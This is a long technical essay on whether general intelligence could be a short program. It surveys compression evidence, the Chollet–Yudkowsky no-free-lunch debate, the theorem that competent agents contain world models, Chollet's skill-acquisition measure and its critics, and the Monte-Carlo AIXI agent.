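How much structure the real world has is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data look like the random data that the theorems assume. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews and one of recorded speech with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, and counted the size of the decompression program too. They then shuffled each data set and compressed it again to check that the savings did not come only from an inefficient file format.

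| Data | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| Recorded speech | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If the reviews were random data, the chance of compressing them this far would be less than one in 10^1,292,913,987. The chance would be even smaller for the speech recordings.

Learning also requires structure in the relation between inputs and labels. Goldblum and colleagues measured this structure by using trained neural networks as compressors. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90 percent, recording that label takes about 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for a label with two equally likely values. The total must also include the size of the network, which they compressed too. On most of their data sets, which included tables and photographs, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels.

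#### One learner for different kinds of data

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether each kind of data has its own structure and needs its own learner. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Engineers designed this kind of network for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring columns in a table need not be related, but the network still predicted well. A mathematical guarantee based only on the simplicity of its solutions accounted for most of its accuracy.

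Language models also favour simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer, much as in Solomonoff induction, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights tended to produce simple sequences. These networks had never seen any data, so their preference came from the learner itself.

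Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem. They note that code for a nearly state-of-the-art vision model fits in 280 characters. That count excludes the software library the code calls and everything the model learns in training.

This is good evidence that the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out a compact core, but weaker evidence that one exists. People mostly collect data in which they expect to find patterns, so such data sets may be more learnable than the world as a whole. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers cannot run many simple algorithms, because they do limited computation on each input. The compressed reviews still take up hundreds of megabytes, so a learner can benefit from structure and still have a great deal to learn, although a better compressor might shrink the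 reviews further.

### Whether human intelligence is general

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet used a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, he reasoned, a problem-solving algorithm makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He said that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses. He doubted that a newly created human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body, because the brain comes with fixed expectations about hands, a mouth and moving eyes.

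Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main example compares ways to predict a coin that may be biased:

- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50 percent and gets close to the coin's true bias within a few hundred flips, whatever that bias is.
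- A person can also notice patterns such as heads, tails, heads, tails, where Laplace's rule only settles near 50 percent.
- Solomonoff induction would find any pattern whose program is much shorter than the data.

All four methods perform equally well if every sequence of flips is equally likely. In a world where the past helps predict the future, each is more general than the one before. If the coin is fair, the more general methods lose very little. Yudkowsky adds that people can work on the Moon, where no human ancestor lived, because the regularities they rely on hold there too.

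He answers the octopus example the same way. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed rule, or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Both start with a 73 percent chance of heads. But if the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the second rule's estimate falls to about 13 percent after 1,000 flips and keeps improving. The 98 imaginary flips are built-in knowledge that gives the learner a head start without permanently limiting it.

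Yudkowsky is right that the theorem cannot show that human intelligence is narrow in our world, because it averages over worlds in which nobody can learn anything. Chollet's examples about bodies and brains are separate evidence, but they don't establish how wide a range of things humans can learn.

#### Specialisation in the brain

DragonGod's main evidence for the ensemble hypothesis is that the brain has specialised circuits, which could mean that the world's structure is too varied for one procedure to exploit. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* also argues that perception is much older than abstract reasoning, so evolution has had longer to refine it and its design should be closer to the best possible one. If the best design for recognising faces is specialised, the same may be true of other abilities.

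The evidence from infants is weaker. Besides the narrowing from monkey faces to human ones, the post cites studies in which Caucasian infants recognised familiar faces from four racial groups at three months, but only Caucasian faces at nine months. In both cases the infants ended up best at recognising the kinds of faces they saw most, and a general learner that fits itself to its data could narrow in the same way.

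Even so, showing that the world has structure does not settle which kind of learner exploits it best. Faces, grammar and falling objects all have regularities, but these could differ and require different mechanisms. The convolutional network that predicted airline delays is some evidence for a shared mechanism, although classifying the rows of a table is much easier than doing everything a person does.

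#### LeCun and Hassabis

The same dispute resurfaced in December 2025. Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he argued that people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot solve. He also pointed out that computers beat people at chess and arithmetic, and that many animals outperform them at some tasks.

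Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). He said that arguments like LeCun's confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "in fact extremely general" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*). In a later paper, which the same article covers, Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the brain can handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. They propose judging systems by how fast they adapt instead.

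The claim about fractions is true, but it applies to any machine. Suppose each problem requires a yes or no answer for every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, so there are about 2^(1.1 trillion) possible problems. A system with a billion bits of memory has at most 2^(1 billion) possible states, and each state produces one set of answers, so the system can solve only a vanishingly small share of the problems, however well designed it is. A machine with this limit could still do everything people want from it.

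#### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that anyone who claims an agent is general must specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to measure success, and how much computing, memory, data and time the agent may use. Without these details, Majumdar considers the claim undefined rather than false. With them, the agent's generality can be defined as its average performance on tasks drawn from the specified distribution.

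Majumdar also finds that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from counting as generally intelligent. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 99 percent of tasks and succeeds on exactly 99 percent. If 0.1 percent of the probability moves from tasks it solves to tasks it fails, its success rate falls only to 98.9 percent, but it no longer qualifies. This fragility is a good reason to distrust a sharp line between general and narrow systems, but it does not make degrees of generality meaningless.

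The Legg–Hutter score meets Majumdar's demand for a distribution by using the universal prior over environments, defined on a chosen reference machine. A claim about a compact core also needs a distribution. LeCun's point about unimaginable problems is not evidence against a small mechanism for the tasks that people face. Hassabis's confidence in the brain does not show that the mechanism for those tasks is small.

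### What a competent agent must contain

A learner that can exploit the world's structure still has to find out what the world is like. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a model of its world. Such an agent therefore cannot work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could act intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

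*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses of "world model" that range from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues use the term specifically for an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

Their theorem assumes that:

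- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in
- the agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other
- the probabilities never change
- the agent does not choose its actions at random
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

The last condition defines competence. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72 percent of the time. A goal can also consist of alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer.

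#### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof is a method for extracting the model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a door opens 70 percent of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to learn this figure from the robot's behavior. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button first and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes.

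The robot has to choose a button before it pushes the door. With k = 6, the door has a 65 percent chance of opening more than six times, so the best choice is blue. With k = 7, it has a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times, so the best choice is red. An observer can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the door opens about seven times in ten. Longer goals give a more precise estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole model of the environment.

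If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| True probability P | Steps n | Allowed failure δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

Making the goals a hundred times longer makes the bound ten times tighter. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But in the last row the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about such a rare event.

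Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent need not contain a model of its environment if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. The requirement applies to agents that pursue goals with several steps.

The experiments tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment, and its average error shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on perfect reliability, at least in a small environment.

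#### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds for an agent that makes random choices, provided δ is below 1/2. If δ were 1/2 or more, the agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see exactly which state it is in.

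This second extension is less impressive than it sounds. The goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best strategy is to make one informed choice at the start and then move at random, which works because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that an agent might not need to know the hidden world if the goals referred only to what it can observe, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

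#### A short learner with large content

The theorem requires an agent to contain information about its environment, but how much depends on the environment. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms with ten doors each, and every door leads to a fixed room chosen at random. Recording where one door leads takes about 10 bits, so the full map takes about 100,000 bits. Because the destinations are fixed, P is always 0 or 1 and the formula's error bound is zero, so the entire map can be recovered from a competent agent's choices.

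A short program can carry out the extraction, so the agent's own Kolmogorov complexity must be at least about 100,000 bits. Legg's theorem about predictors has a similar form. But a learner that walks around and records where each door leads needs only a few lines of code, and the map is the content it learns. Without the map, the learner does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it would have to choose between the buttons before exploring.

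Now suppose that door number d in room r always leads to room r + d, counting on from room 1 after room 1,000. The agent still has to contain the map, but this one rule generates the whole map. The theorem therefore proves that a competent agent is at least about as complex as the dynamics it must know, not that it is large. But real text and speech still contain a lot of information after compression, so an agent that is competent in the real world probably holds a lot too.

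Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If people cannot gather enough data in advance, the agent has to learn as it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds. Discovering a short learning algorithm would not remove the need to learn that model.

The proof uses only a small set of simple goals, but the model it recovers contains enough information to pursue any goal in the same environment. An agent that learned a few tasks thoroughly could therefore have most of the knowledge needed for many others, which supports the idea that a single learner could be broadly capable. However, the agent may not be able to use that knowledge well. The rules of chess are a complete model of the game, but a player can know them without knowing which moves are good.

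## Scoring learners with Chollet's measure

A competent agent must contain a model of its world. Engineers can build in this model, or the agent can learn it from a lot of data or a little. The Legg–Hutter score doesn't reflect where the model came from, because it depends only on how much reward the agent collects. Under Chollet's measure, a learner scores higher if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and data.

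### Buying skill

Chollet argues that developers who know a task in advance can give a system any level of skill at it, through either built-in knowledge or training data. For example, an engineer can solve a puzzle from an IQ test and write the solution as a program.

With enough data, a program can master a task without getting better at generalizing. Chollet describes a program that stores many situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response from the most similar stored one. The program can handle small differences between situations, but more data does not help it handle larger ones. Still, a video game can generate unlimited examples, so with enough storage the program could master any video game.

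Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

High skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that could have gone into learning many other things. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess involves. Human players do use these abilities, but the builders of Deep Blue found a way for a machine to play well with almost none of them.

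By this standard, high reward in many environments shows only skill. The lookup table that almost matches AIXI's score is an extreme case, since every answer in it had to come from somewhere else. Chollet also objects that Legg and Hutter try to put all intelligence on one absolute scale, without reference to human tasks.

### What the measure counts

The measure separates a learner from what it produces. For each task the learner writes a "skill program", which is a frozen copy of its abilities at that task. A training algorithm for neural networks is a learner, for example, and the trained network that plays one particular game is a skill program. Each step of training goes as follows:

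1. The task generates a situation, such as a position on a chess board.
2. The learner writes a skill program without seeing that situation.
3. The skill program responds, and the task returns a score and some feedback, which may be partial or late.
4. The learner uses the feedback to update itself.

When training ends, the last skill program faces a new series of situations without any further help from the learner. Several of the measure's terms come from this setup:

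- The skill of a program is its average total score in such a test.
- The skill threshold, θ, is the level at which a program counts as having solved the task. Whoever uses the measure chooses it.
- The task value, ω, is a number for how much that person cares about the task. It can be zero.
- A curriculum, C, is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one course of training.
- A learner's scope is the set of tasks that have some value and that the learner can solve after a suitable curriculum.

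The other terms are amounts of information, which Chollet measures with a relative form of Kolmogorov complexity. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. If x is a record of a million coin flips and y is the same record backwards, K(x) is about a million bits but K(x | y) is tiny, because a short program can reverse y.

Let S be the shortest program that reaches the skill threshold, and let L₀ be the learner before training, including its code and everything it has stored.

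#### Built-in knowledge

P = [K(S) − K(S | L₀)] / K(S)

P is the share of the solution that the untrained learner already supplies. If S takes 1,000 bits by itself and 800 bits with the learner's help, P is 0.2.

#### Experience

E = Σₜ [K(S | Lₜ) − K(S | Lₜ, dataₜ)] / K(S)

Here Lₜ is the learner at step t, and dataₜ is the data it receives then. Each term is the number of bits in that data that are relevant to the solution and that the learner does not yet have. Irrelevant noise and repeated lessons that the learner has already absorbed add nothing.

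Under Chollet's measure, slow learners accumulate more experience from the same repeated lesson. Suppose a lesson contains 100 relevant bits. A learner that absorbs them all the first time has 100 bits of experience, however often the lesson is repeated. Another learner absorbs half of what it is missing each time, so the lesson contains 100 bits that are new to it, then 50, then 25, and its total experience approaches 200 bits.

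#### Generalisation difficulty

GD = K(S | R, L₀) / K(S)

R is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. The difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when R and the untrained learner are both available. (Chollet also defines a version that leaves out the learner.)

One of Chollet's examples uses points on a line, each labelled true or false. The training data are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. That program is longer because it has to store the data.

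This notion of difficulty conflicts with Occam's razor. If the simplest rule for the past also holds for the future, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to anyone's score. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example, earns no credit. Chollet admits that this may seem counter-intuitive, but argues that the shortest program for past behaviour leaves out everything that behaviour did not require, so being ready for new situations takes extra bits. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get candy, for instance, would be poorly prepared for other situations.

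The argument is convincing when training examples are few or one-sided. But when the training data is broad, the simplest rule often generalises, as Lattimore and Hutter's error bound shows. Chollet's measure gives no credit for learning that rule.

### The formula and a worked example

Chollet's full formula is:

Score = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every curriculum that brings the learner up to the threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A learner that reaches the threshold in half of its possible curricula therefore gets about half the credit. Chollet gives a second version for the highest skill a learner can reach, but prefers the threshold version because people usually want adequate performance using few resources.

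Without the weights and probabilities, the formula reduces to a simple form:

Score = difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two learners end up equally skilled at a task whose solution takes 1,000 bits and whose difficulty is 0.5. Learner A starts with 200 of those bits and needs 300 more from experience, while Learner B starts with 800 and needs 100 more.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
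|---|---|---|
| Built-in knowledge, P | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Experience, E | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P + E | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score in the simple form | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 |
| Highest possible difficulty in the full formula | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score with the full formula's difficulty | 1.0, if its difficulty is 0.5 | At most 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 |

Learner B needed only a third as much experience as Learner A, and someone who watched both train would probably call it the faster learner. It scores lower because its builders had already given it most of the knowledge the task requires.

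The last two rows differ from the simple form because difficulty in the full formula depends on the learner. B's built-in knowledge leaves only 200 bits of the solution missing, so the task's difficulty for B cannot exceed 0.2. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers a learner's score in two ways, by raising the denominator and lowering the numerator. A learner that starts with the whole solution faces zero difficulty and scores zero, and this includes the enormous table of ready-made answers that can do so well on the Legg–Hutter score.

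If learner A follows fixed rules, everything it writes can be computed from its starting state and its data. It obtained only 500 of the solution's 1,000 bits from these, so it can't have written the shortest solution. It must have reached the threshold with another program, which Chollet's definition allows. A rule-following learner that does write the shortest solution has a P + E of at least about 1, so its score in the simple form is never much above 1.

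### What the score reveals about size

The formula has no term for the length of the learner. If a trillion bits of old telephone directories are added to learner A, P is still 0.2 and the score is still 1.0, because the directories are useless for the task. Chollet says that his measure "only minimally penalizes" large systems with irrelevant knowledge, and that the small penalty comes from the overhead of finding the relevant part.

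Even this overhead seems to help the larger system under the formula. If pointing to the useful part of a trillion bits takes 40 bits, the learner supplies 160 bits of the solution instead of 200. It counts as having less prior knowledge, so its score rises slightly.

A short learner must start with little knowledge of each task, at least when there are many unrelated tasks. A 100,000-bit learner cannot hold much more than 100,000 bits of information about anything. It could start with the whole solution to a single task if that solution took 1,000 bits. But if its scope contains a million such tasks, and their solutions have nothing in common, it can start with an average of at most 0.01 percent of each solution.

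However, a learner with little built-in knowledge can still be a long program. DragonGod's ensemble hypothesis describes a learner that could combine thousands of specialised methods. Its code might be enormous and still contain few bits about the solution to any particular task. A learner with a high score therefore can't contain a large store of answers, but its procedure for finding them may be large and complicated.

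Chollet's formula also lowers a learner's score for its assumptions about how to learn, although he regards such assumptions as part of intelligence. L₀ includes the learning procedure, so any assumption in it that shortens the description of a solution raises P. For instance, a learner that assumes most patterns are symmetrical would get less credit for solving symmetrical puzzles.

### Computing time

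Learner A scores 1.0 whether it takes a second or a billion years to write its skill program. Chollet left out computing on purpose, because he thought that efficient use of information was the most useful target for research in 2019. He suggests several costs that others could add to the formula:

- the computing needed to run a skill program
- the computing the learner needs to write one
- the delay before it is ready
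- the energy used in learning or acting
- the danger involved in gathering experience, which matters to animals because exploring can kill them

Chollet expects these to matter in particular applications. He notes that a learner that needs little information often also saves energy and avoids risk.

The omission also affects what counts as knowledge. If the threshold in chess is perfect play, the shortest solution is probably an exhaustive search, a program containing the rules and a few instructions for trying every line of play. Suppose, for illustration, that the program is 5,000 bits long and the rules account for 4,500 of them. A learner that knows only the rules then has a P of 0.9, although it may play terribly. Similarly, someone who knows the public number in an RSA code counts as already having the secret primes, because a short program could eventually find them.

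Under relative Kolmogorov complexity, a learner counts as already having everything that follows from its knowledge, however long the derivation would take. Much of what people call intelligence consists of working out such consequences in a reasonable time. Since a skill program counts under this definition even if it could never finish running, the definition cannot help decide whether general intelligence has a short program that is feasible to run.

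### The knowledge people start with

A fair comparison between people and machines requires an account of what people know at birth. Chollet takes a position between the extremes that the mind is a set of evolved mechanisms and that it is a blank slate. People acquire most of their skills after birth, including many that evolution could not have prepared them for, but they learn some things far more easily than others. Chollet considers innate assumptions to make learning possible rather than limit it, because nobody can learn from data without assuming something about the data.

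For a list of these assumptions he turns to Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology. It proposes four innate systems:

- Objects: the world divides into things that move as connected wholes, continue to exist, and affect one another only by contact.
- Agents: some of those things have goals and pursue them efficiently. If one object follows another, it may be chasing it.
- Numbers: people can compare, add and subtract small quantities, whether they see them or hear them.
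- Space: people have notions of distance, direction, and inside and outside, which they use to find their way around.

*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) quotes the theory's originators as saying that there may also be a fifth system, for social partners. Chollet grants that psychologists have not settled the list, but he treats it as a reasonable basis for tests, including his own, ARC. He also recommends that engineers build the same assumptions into general AI systems.

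Core Knowledge adds to the size of a learner, but evolution can write only limited knowledge into genes. Chollet points out that natural selection can encode only facts that affect survival and stay true for a very long time. He therefore expects people to have little innate knowledge that other primates lack. This is a reason to think that human built-in knowledge is modest, but nobody has measured it in bits. A program that could pick out objects and goals in ordinary scenes might be much longer than the four short descriptions above.

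### General for human purposes

Chollet's definition applies only to a chosen range of tasks, and he thinks it should be the range of human tasks. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested many people at running, swimming and throwing, their results would correlate, and we could call the common factor general fitness. Human bodies can also do far more than evolution prepared them for, such as climbing Everest. Neither fact implies that a fit person could handle any physical task, such as surviving on Venus.

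Chollet finds the same pattern in thinking. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, a skill close to ordinary navigation. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They pack flat shapes well and solid shapes less well, and can hardly pack four-dimensional ones.

Chollet concludes that general intelligence comes in degrees and is always relative to some set of tasks. People's own intelligence also affects which abilities they notice. An octopus's camouflage is complex and adaptable, but people rarely call it intelligent because it isn't much like anything they do.

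Whether generality is defined as universal or human affects the case for a compact core. Chollet argues that AI is open-ended, "not a single one-time riddle to be solved". He reasons that it would be such a riddle if a universal algorithm for intelligence existed and the brain ran it, and that reverse-engineering the brain might then be the quickest way to solve it. Yet restricting generality to human tasks could make a small learner easier to build, since the learner would have to exploit only the kinds of structure that those tasks share.

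### Objections to the measure

Gurevich, a logician and computer scientist, likes the idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds its formal version unconvincing. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. In addition, the formula's terms for difficulty, built-in knowledge and experience depend on K or its relative form, which no program can compute. Gurevich shows that no program can even approximate K to within a fixed number of bits.

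File compression can set an upper limit on K, but that does not help much here, because built-in knowledge (P) is calculated from the difference between two values of K. Suppose the shortest known solution takes 1,200 bits by itself and 900 with the learner's help, which gives an estimated P of 0.25. If the true shortest lengths are 1,000 and 200, P is actually 0.8.

Another problem is that a task's difficulty depends on the choice of reference machine. Gurevich considers a task whose difficulty is 1/100, because 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is missing. Every program might need an extra million bits on another machine, such as one that accepts only programs beginning with a million zeros. The difficulty would then be 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so a very easy task would become a very hard one.

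On that machine, learner A's score rises from 1.0 to about 2,000, and the limit on learner B's score rises from 0.22 to about 1,100. A stays ahead, but its lead falls from a factor of more than four to a factor of less than two. Gurevich accepts that people could agree on a single machine with little built-in information, though this would not make the quantities computable.

The measure also depends on which tasks people choose and how much they value each. Suppose one learner scores 1.0 on visual puzzles and 0.2 on language tasks, while another scores 0.2 on puzzles and 0.8 on language. With equal weights, the first wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If language counts three times as much as puzzles, the second wins by 0.65 to 0.4. Chollet calls the value of a set of tasks subjective. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing tasks by including every computable environment, but the weights then depend on their choice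 of reference machine.

The measure can also fail to reward breadth. If each learner's average covered only the tasks it could learn, a specialist with a single task could outrank a learner that handled thousands. Chollet therefore says that a fair comparison needs a shared set of tasks and a skill threshold that all the systems can reach. But if the set contains only tasks that all the systems can learn, a broader system gets no credit for the other tasks it can learn. Breadth counts only when somebody fixes a wide set of tasks in advance and gives a system zero for each task it cannot learn.

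The computer scientist Leslie Valiant expressed a more basic doubt when Gurevich asked him about Chollet's definition. He replied that any such model should identify the real phenomenon it describes, and that everyday ideas of intelligence are too broad for any model to fit well. He prefers to study what he calls "educability", which he has defined explicitly.

Chollet anticipates part of this criticism. He does not present his formula as the one true definition, and says its main value is to change how researchers think about general AI. Gurevich likewise thinks the approach does not really need its mathematical foundation. Most of the objections do not apply to the idea as guidance: a comparison of two learners should account for what each one knew and how much practice it had. But a formula that nobody can compute, and whose results vary so much between machines, is poor evidence about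 how many bits a mind requires.

### The 10,000-line conjecture

In March 2026, Chollet also discussed how much code AGI might need, on a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator. He suggested that it might take fewer than 10,000 lines, working on a large knowledge base, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatically generated summary of the episode. One chapter of the episode, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, is titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?"

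At 40 characters per line, 10,000 lines come to 3.2 million bits, or 400 kilobytes, about 1/1,900 of the upper limit set by the human genome. This figure covers only the learner. The conjecture does not limit the size of the knowledge base, which is content.

#### The reasons for it

In an analogy that Summify reports, the code would embody something like the scientific method, which is short compared with the knowledge scientists have gained by using it. This fits a small learner that acquires a lot of knowledge. But a short account of the scientific method leaves out how scientists come up with good hypotheses, and the method of trying every hypothesis is short but infeasible. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a short program exists more than the claim that such a program would be feasible to run.

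The summary also describes human intelligence as complex and messy. Chollet hopes to identify the principles behind it and build a system that implements them as well as possible, without copying the biology. A designed system could well be tidier than an evolved one, but this does not indicate whether it would take 10,000 lines of code or 10 million.

According to the minimum description length principle, the shortest model of some data is the most likely to generalise. This is an argument for short models, but a learner that finds them need not be short itself.

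#### Ndea's approach

Chollet is trying to build such a system at Ndea, a company he founded with Mike Knoop. According to Y Combinator's *Ndea*, the company was founded in 2024 and has 15 people. Ndea uses program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that explains the data. Deep learning instead adjusts the numbers inside a large network a little at a time. Chollet calls his planned alternative "symbolic descent", and Ndea describes the aim as a new branch of machine learning.

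According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, the system keeps a library of reusable building blocks and combines them into a program for each new problem, much as a software engineer uses existing code. It adds useful new abstractions to the library as it discovers them, so later solutions can be shorter.

A ten-step solution built from a library of 100 blocks is one of 100^10, or 10^20, possible sequences. If the library grows to 200 blocks and the new ones shorten that solution to four steps, there are only 200^4, or 1.6 billion, possible sequences. A guide that narrowed each step to five likely blocks would leave 625 to try. Summify mentions deep learning as a way to guide this kind of search.

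The guide and the library could make exhaustive search unnecessary, but both contain information that would not be in the 10,000 lines. If the system learns them itself, they count as learned content, and the learner is still small. If people have to supply them, the line count leaves out much of the design.

Some evidence suggests that one symbolic method can work in different fields. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger adapted a program-finder they had built for visual puzzles, and it rediscovered equations from physics, biology and business in sparse, noisy data. But according to Summify, Chollet gives Ndea's full plan only around a 10 to 15 percent chance of success.

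#### How the conjecture relates to the definition

The 2019 definition gives learners of different lengths the same score if their relevant knowledge and experience are the same, so the figure of 10,000 lines does not follow from it. The definition does support the conjecture's separation between a learner and its skill programs. Chollet treats the learner as a machine for writing programs, and says that his formalism should encourage research on program synthesis. This is consistent with a small learner that has a large collection of skill programs, but also with a large learner.

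Under the definition, anything in the knowledge base that helped with a new task would be part of L₀, so it would count as built-in knowledge even though it added nothing to the 10,000 lines. The system could still score well on tasks its knowledge base did not cover.

The search for short models is harder to reconcile with the 2019 paper. Under its formula, a learner that only finds the simplest program consistent with its training can succeed only at tasks of zero difficulty, so it scores zero. One way to avoid this is for the learner to model all the data, including the situations, and not just the correct responses. The shortest model of everything it has seen can retain information that the shortest model of the correct responses would discard.

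Chollet's earlier view that AI is not a single riddle also seems to conflict with the hope for a few fundamental principles. The two are compatible if the 10,000 lines are meant only for the kinds of task people care about. The code would then include assumptions about objects, goals, numbers and space, or the system would have to find them in its knowledge base.

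## Testing the definitions on systems that have been built

Chollet's 10,000-line system is still a conjecture, but researchers have built working systems and tests from both definitions. The evidence for or against a compact core depends on how long each system's code is, what information it learned or received from people, how much computing it used, and what range of tasks it could handle. If general intelligence has a compact core, some system should eventually combine short code with broad ability on affordable hardware.

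### An agent built from AIXI's equation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first direct approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. The agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's methods of predicting and planning with ones that need less computation. It considers a far smaller class of models than the earlier AIXItl, which tries every program up to some length.

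The agent predicts the next bit by assuming that its chance of being 1 depends only on the most recent bits. Each model is a tree of questions, such as "Was the last bit a 1?" and "Was the one before it?", with a count of the 0s and 1s that followed each set of answers. There are 5 possible trees that use at most the last two bits, 26 that use at most the last three, and 458,330 that use at most the last five. In five of its nine test games, the agent used up to the last 96 bits.

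An algorithm called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all these trees exactly, giving smaller trees more weight. At each point, it gives half the weight to trees that stop there and half to trees that ask another question. This lets it update the average by changing only about 97 entries for each new bit, however many trees it averages.

To plan, AIXI would consider every possible future. In the version of Pac-Man that Veness and colleagues used, there are about 5 × 10^21 possible sequences of actions and observations over four moves, even without counting rewards. Their agent instead used its learned model to simulate 500 possible futures before each move, and ran more simulations of moves that had turned out well in earlier ones. Go programs already used this technique, called Monte Carlo tree search.

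#### Results in nine games

The agent started each game without knowing the rules. With enough experience and search, it came close to the best possible play in eight small games. It also did at least as well as two other learning programs. The table gives the resources it needed in four of the games.

| Game | Rounds of experience | Simulations per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
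| Choosing between two doors, one hiding a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

The agent was general in principle but learned very slowly, whereas a child can learn tic-tac-toe in a few games. Chollet's measure would raise the agent's score for starting with little built-in knowledge and lower it for needing so much experience.

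The ninth game, Pac-Man with a restricted view, has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. One likely reason is that its memory held only 96 bits, which is fewer than four rounds of Pac-Man at 26 bits each.

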